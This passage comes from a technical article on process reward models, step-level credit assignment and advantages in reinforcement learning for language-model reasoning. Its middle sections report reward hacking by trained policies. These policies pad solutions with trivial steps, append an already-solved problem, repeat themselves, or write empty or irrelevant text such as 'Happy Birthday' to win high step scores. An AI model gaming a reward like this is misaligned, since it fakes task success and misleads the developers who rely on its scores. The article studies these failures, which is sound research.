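Only the last rule gives the sound first line positive credit. Averaged over many solutions, however, all three rules give that line the same credit. Under the final-result rule, the line receives 1 − 0.70 = +0.30 when a solution succeeds and 0 − 0.70 = −0.70 when it fails. Solutions that begin with it succeed 80 per cent of the time, so its average credit is 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.70 = +0.10, which equals its advantage.

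This works because an amount fixed before the policy chooses its step has no effect on the average update. For any such amount $b(s)$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

If each step is credited with the sum of its own advantage and all later ones, it receives $R - V^{\mu}(s_h)$. The subtracted value depends only on the text before the step, so the average update is the same as when training on final answers, whichever model wrote the rollouts.

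Crediting a step with its own advantage alone gives the same average update as training on final answers only when the completer is the policy itself. For this reason, Setlur and colleagues reject adding the policy's own advantages to the outcome reward. Their formula would credit a step with $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\pi}$. Since $Q^{\pi}$ and $A^{\pi}$ differ only by an amount fixed before the step, the average update would be $1+\alpha$ times the update for final answers, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate.

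The equality holds for averages, but real training uses samples. Under the final-result rule, the credit for the first cookie line is +0.30 or −0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.40 around an average of 0.10. GRPO has this noise too. In the formula Yang and colleagues give, it subtracts the average reward of a group of solutions to the same problem from each solution's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven solutions in ten are correct, every token of a correct solution gets +0.65 and every token of a wrong one gets −1.53, even the tokens in a correct first line. An exact advantage would remove this noise, but estimating it from a few rollouts adds a different kind of noise and uses computation that could have produced more solutions.

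### Rewarding the value itself

The usual objective, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, adds up the rewards for all the steps. If those rewards are values, like *Math-Shepherd*'s labels, padding a solution with extra steps can raise its total reward. In the earlier cookie example, repeating "16 people share the cookies" ten times made a wrong solution outscore the correct one. The labels would be just as misleading with unlimited rollouts, because the problem does not come from sampling error.

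Theorem 7 of Jia and colleagues shows that values can also mislead when every solution has the same length. In their example, a policy takes two steps. If it goes left first, the second step can earn 1 or 0, and if it goes right, the second step can earn ⅔ or ½. The rollout policy always picks the worse second step, so it earns 0 on the left and ½ on the right. It goes left first, so the starting value is 0.

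| Steps | Final result | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, bad finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, good finish | ⅔ | ½ + ⅔ = 1⅙ | ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ |
| Right, bad finish | ½ | ½ + ½ = 1 | ½ + 0 = ½ |

A policy trained on the Q-values goes right and ends with ⅔, when it could have had 1. The Q-value of going right depends on how the completer would finish, and it counts in the total even though the policy finishes differently. If the step rewards are advantages instead, the next step subtracts that Q-value, so it cancels out of the sum.

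With the same numbers, suppose a step gets credit only for its own advantage. Going right has an advantage of ½ and going left has 0, so a policy that looks at one advantage at a time goes right and also ends with ⅔. It does better than the completer, which earns nothing, but misses the best result because the completer could not finish well after going left.

Process advantage verifiers credit steps in this way, so a policy can learn something from them that it would not learn from final answers. The objective of Setlur and colleagues averages the prover's advantages over partial solutions that the previous version of the policy wrote. A step therefore gets no credit for the better states it leads to later. If the partial solutions came from the policy being optimised, the advantages would add up to that policy's average result minus a constant, and the extra term would add no new goal.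 The outcome term keeps the policy from just imitating the prover. In the two-step example, a policy that can already finish well scores 1 for going left and ⅔ + α/2 for going right, so the prover misleads it only if the weight α is above ⅔.

A simpler remedy for padding keeps the values but makes them cancel. *Math-Shepherd*'s successors have tried several versions. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, and adds a reward for a correct final answer. Everything from step $k$ onwards then adds up to

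$$\alpha\, r_k + R,$$

where $r_k$ is the PRM's score for that step alone. For the last step the total is just $R$. With α = 1, the padded wrong solution to the cookie problem earns 0.70 in total and the correct one earns 1.80, however many times the wrong one repeats its idle line.

### What the theory assumes

Theorem 6 of Jia and colleagues extends the result for advantages to a reward model that has learned them imperfectly. Suppose that its scores miss the true advantages by ε (the root-mean-square error over the training data), and that training comes within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best policy for those scores. The policy's final results then fall short of the best possible by at most

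$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}.$$

The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between how often any policy could take a step and how often that step occurs in the data. With ten steps, a coverage factor of 100 and an error of only 0.05, the first term is 10. Results lie between 0 and 1, so a term that large guarantees nothing about them. The theorem supports the choice of advantages as a target but gives little assurance about a particular trained model.

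Their main result, Theorem 1, concerns how much data each kind of supervision needs. A developer has $n$ complete attempts by one policy and knows only the total reward for each. The developer looks for a reward function over single steps whose sums come closest to those totals, in the least-squares sense, and then uses it as if someone had recorded a reward at every step. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in predicting the average total of any policy is at most of the order of

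$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the developer considers. The proof assumes that the true step reward belongs to this set, that the attempts are independent, that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the data cover the steps other policies would take. Under these assumptions, outcome supervision needs at most a polynomial factor more data than process supervision. The factor is not always small. To keep this bound at the same level when the number of steps doubles, a developer would need eight times as many attempts.

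Surprisingly, the theorem requires coverage only of single steps, even though coverage of whole attempts can be much worse. If a new policy takes each of 20 steps twice as often as the old one did, some whole attempts become $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. In a board game, different attempts pass through the same positions, so coverage of single positions can still be good. Written solutions rarely have this advantage, because when the state includes all the text so far, the last state is the whole solution. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of complete attempts. Process supervision has the same difficulty, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but both may need impractical amounts of data. The theorem also applies only to data collected in advance, whereas language models usually write new solutions throughout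 training.

The theorem also does not address whether the reasoning is sound. It defines step rewards as amounts that add up to the outcome, and it bounds the error in the total. A person who marks "there are 2 days in a day" as wrong in a solution with the right answer gives information that the total does not contain and that no amount of outcome data, in the theorem's sense, would recover.

### Reasoning errors after training

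Uesato and colleagues measured what this means for the reasoning itself. Their policies had 70 billion parameters and learned by expert iteration, in which a policy writes many solutions, a selection rule picks the good ones, and the policy trains on those before starting again. They compared three rules:

- Training on final answers kept solutions that reached the right answer.
- Training against an ORM kept the highest-scoring of 96 complete solutions to each problem.
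- Training against a PRM with human labels chose the best of 96 candidates for each step before moving on to the next.

For each trained policy, two people checked the reasoning in 200 GSM8K solutions with correct answers. The low end of each range in the table is the share of solutions in which both found a mistake, the high end is the share in which at least one did, and the main figure is the average of the two. Some policies started from a model prompted with only five example solutions, and the others from a model fine-tuned on the human-written solutions in GSM8K.

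| Starting model | Trained against | Trace error | Range | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Final answers | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% | 16.6% |
| Prompted | ORM | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Final answers | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Human-labelled PRM | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% | 12.9% |

In every row, a reward model also selected the answer from 96 solutions at test time. This model was the PRM in the last row and an ORM in the others.

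Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error needs process feedback or a reward model that imitates it. Their best trace error was 12.4 per cent for training on final answers alone, 5.5 per cent for training against an outcome reward model, and 3.8 per cent for process-based training. But the process-based policy had also learned from human-written solutions. Among policies that had learned from such solutions, all three kinds of training gave trace errors within half a percentage point of one another. Fine-tuning followed by training on final answers gave a trace error of 12.1 per cent without a reward model to choose the answer, so much of the improvement in that group came from selection at test time.

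The comparison between 12.4 and 5.5 is fairer because the starting model and the method of choosing answers were the same, but it is still uncertain. If a mistake counts only when both people found it, the policy trained on final answers did slightly better, with 2.1 per cent against 2.6. The gap between 12.4 and 5.5 therefore comes entirely from solutions on which the two people disagreed. Some of these may have been confusing rather than wrong, which would still matter to a student.

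A perfect ORM would score a finished solution 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, so training against it would be training on final answers with a stricter selection. The actual ORM was imperfect, and it agreed with human step labels more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on. It probably scored right answers with muddled reasoning lower than right answers with clear reasoning. If so, the policy's reasoning improved because the ORM did not fit its outcome labels exactly.

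### How policies exploit a learned step reward

Most departures from the target do harm instead. Pan and colleagues explain why these departures matter more as training continues. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and as the policy changes, its text becomes less like the reward model's training data. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and training reinforces whatever text it overrates.

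Padding exploits the way developers combine step scores. In *ScalePRM* (2025), 40 per cent of one reward came from the share of steps that the PRM judged correct, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If a solution has two correct steps and one wrong one, the share is 0.67. Splitting each correct step into ten raises it to 20 in 21, or 0.95, though the mathematics is unchanged. In other runs, the policy failed the problem and then appended a different problem that was already solved, which earned the full reward of 1.0. With one kind of reward, this took only 50 to 100 training steps for PRMs; outcome reward models are open to the same trick, but the one tested did not collapse until about step 400.

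Policies trained on process rewards also often repeat themselves. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that with ordinary PRMs the reward rose quickly while the policy repeated itself and its accuracy fell. Its own method, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, avoided this. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques repeated identical ones, and its process reward rose as its outcome reward declined. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes some policies that insert many correct but unnecessary steps and others that write extremely few steps, with no gain in accuracy from either.

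When a reward model looks for mistakes, a policy can earn a high reward by writing almost nothing. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One of the PRMs they tested was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on filtered labels, which had been among the best at finding errors. Its score for the policy's solutions reached 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the PRM to penalize.

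The other PRM, developed by Skywork, estimates the chance of success, and the reward was its score for the last step. Training on this reward produced long, elaborate solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4 per cent. To see what the PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the solutions without changing their mathematics. On problems from the following year, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Style accounted for 43 per cent of the gain, and the rest can't have come from many more right answers.

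The test was hard because the policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A stronger policy might have raised its score by solving more problems correctly. The test also shows that a PRM's resistance to one kind of attack is a poor predictor of its resistance to another. A sequence of 100 tokens, optimised to raise the scores of flawed solutions, lifted the small Skywork PRM's average on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Similar sequences did not raise the Qwen PRM's average on new problems, yet the Qwen PRM failed sooner than the Skywork PRM under ordinary training.

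### Summing scores or taking the lowest

A policy can exploit even a PRM trained on human labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on PRM800K that scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, about as well as the other human-labelled PRM of its size. When they trained a policy on the sum of the PRM's step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the policy's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent.

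They blame the way sums distribute credit. Suppose a solution has two planning steps that score 0.5 each, then a wrong step that scores −0.3 and a last step that scores 0.2. The table shows the credit each step gets from the sum of its own and later scores, and from their alternative, which uses the lowest score.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
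| Plan | +0.5 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Further plan | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Last step | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards encourages planning and discourages calculation, so the policy learns to plan without ever solving the problem. Taking their minimum instead gives the same negative credit to every step up to the worst one, and none to later steps. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, and many developers already use it to combine step scores when choosing among solutions.

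With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3 per cent. But at step 270 the policy began to exploit the PRM by writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, all of which the PRM scored highly. The PRM scores each step from only the text so far, so its scores can't reflect that no solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

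Training with the PRM on all 8,000 problems worked better when final answers were also checked against known answers for about 800 of them. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks for the best version saved during each run.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Final answers only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
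| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combination did best with all three models, and runs with a PRM needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Nearly all of the five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one small competition benchmark, where the combination scored 82.5 per cent and the other two methods 60. On the remaining four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0 per cent and the other two 45.4 and 45.3. The scores are also from the best saved version of each run, so they don't reflect the later collapse of the runs that used the PRM alone.

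Final-answer checks can also accept bad solutions. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer check still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. A filter that marked such solutions as wrong did little to help, because the policy began to produce kinds of repetition that the filter missed.

### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

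The best-known decision against step rewards was made by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for its reasoning model R1, published in January 2025. DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and listed them among its failed attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several well-known projects developed, explains that in general reasoning it is hard to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model to keep up would have complicated the work. For the same reason, DeepSeek used no learned reward model when it trained R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, to reason.

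The laboratory had seen the problem in another part of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a reward model for helpfulness gave high scores to replies that people would not have preferred, and how this could hurt performance on complex reasoning.

These objections apply to both rollout labels and human labels, except that rollouts do not need anyone to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The resulting label, however, measures something other than the step's correctness. The word "inevitably" fits the runs that Cheng and colleagues trained on a PRM alone, but not their runs with a small share of checked answers, which stayed stable under the normal settings. DeepSeek had a stronger practical reason to stop, because training on final answers was already working and checking them took almost no effort.

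### Step rewards from outcome labels without rollouts

Another group of methods keeps the step rewards and drops the separate labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with two copies of a language model. One of them, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_{\phi}$, learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is correct, and its prediction depends on how much more probable it makes the solution than the fixed copy does. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of this ratio divides exactly into steps:

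$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\phi}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad r_k = \beta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{step }k}\log\frac{\pi_{\phi}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the fixed copy writes "8 × 10 = 80 cookies" with probability 0.10, and training on outcomes reduces this to 0.02 in the other copy. With β = 1, the line gets a reward of $\log(0.02/0.10) = -1.61$. If the probability of "8 × 12 = 96 cookies" rises from 0.80 to 0.88, that line gets a reward of +0.10. Neither reward requires labelling the line or sampling a continuation from it. Adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training data brought no further improvement.

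PRIME, short for Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, uses this idea during reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, each round has four stages:

1. The policy writes a group of complete solutions to each problem, as it would in ordinary training on final answers.
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. The reward model updates on the same solutions, with these results as its labels.
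4. The policy updates on the reward model's token rewards together with the results of the check, each compared with the average for the other solutions in the group.

PRIME therefore avoids sampling completions from each step, which takes most of the compute in rollout labeling. It also addresses DeepSeek's worry about retraining, since the reward model keeps learning from the current policy's solutions. The step rewards add up to the reward model's score for the whole solution, so PRIME spreads an outcome prediction over the steps without adding independent information about whether a step is right.

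The comparison by Cheng and colleagues shows little gain from PRIME over training on final answers alone. A model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9 per cent on their five benchmarks, and their own model, trained only on final answers from the same starting point, averaged 48.3 per cent. The two projects used different data and settings, so the 0.6-point gap does not favour either method. PRIME requires outcomes that are either right or wrong, according to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which adapts the idea to agents by learning from comparisons between pairs of attempts.

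### Step rewards in training in 2026

Interest in step rewards has since moved towards agents, which can take dozens of actions before getting a single result. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls credit assignment the field's central technical problem, because a single final reward gives less information about each action as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) also calls credit assignment the core bottleneck, although models such as R1 learned to reason well from final answers. Meanwhile, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes PRMs as widely used for checking steps, search and reinforcement learning.

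Recent training methods mostly use step scores to supplement a result for the whole attempt. *AREX* (2026) trains a research agent with extra rewards for key steps but keeps the correctness of the final answer as its main objective, and does not claim that the extra rewards will solve credit assignment in general. In *DRACO* (2026), a grader assesses an agent's steps against a list of criteria, and the credit for the whole attempt is divided among the steps according to their quality. The total is fixed, so good steps can get more credit only if others get less. Advantages also add up to a fixed total, but *DRACO* divides the credit according to the grader's opinion of each step rather than what followed it.

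*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) observes that existing methods, including PRIME and several based on rollouts, mainly improve how an external reward is spread over an attempt. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) makes the same point about methods that compare groups of attempts, all of which derive a step's credit from outcomes. Its own method has a general-purpose model judge each step directly, and adds the resulting credit to the outcome-based credit. Unlike advantages, these judgements don't cancel out over a solution, so they can teach the policy to prefer sound steps where the final result is the same, but they can also teach it to produce steps that the judging model rates highly whether or not they are sound.
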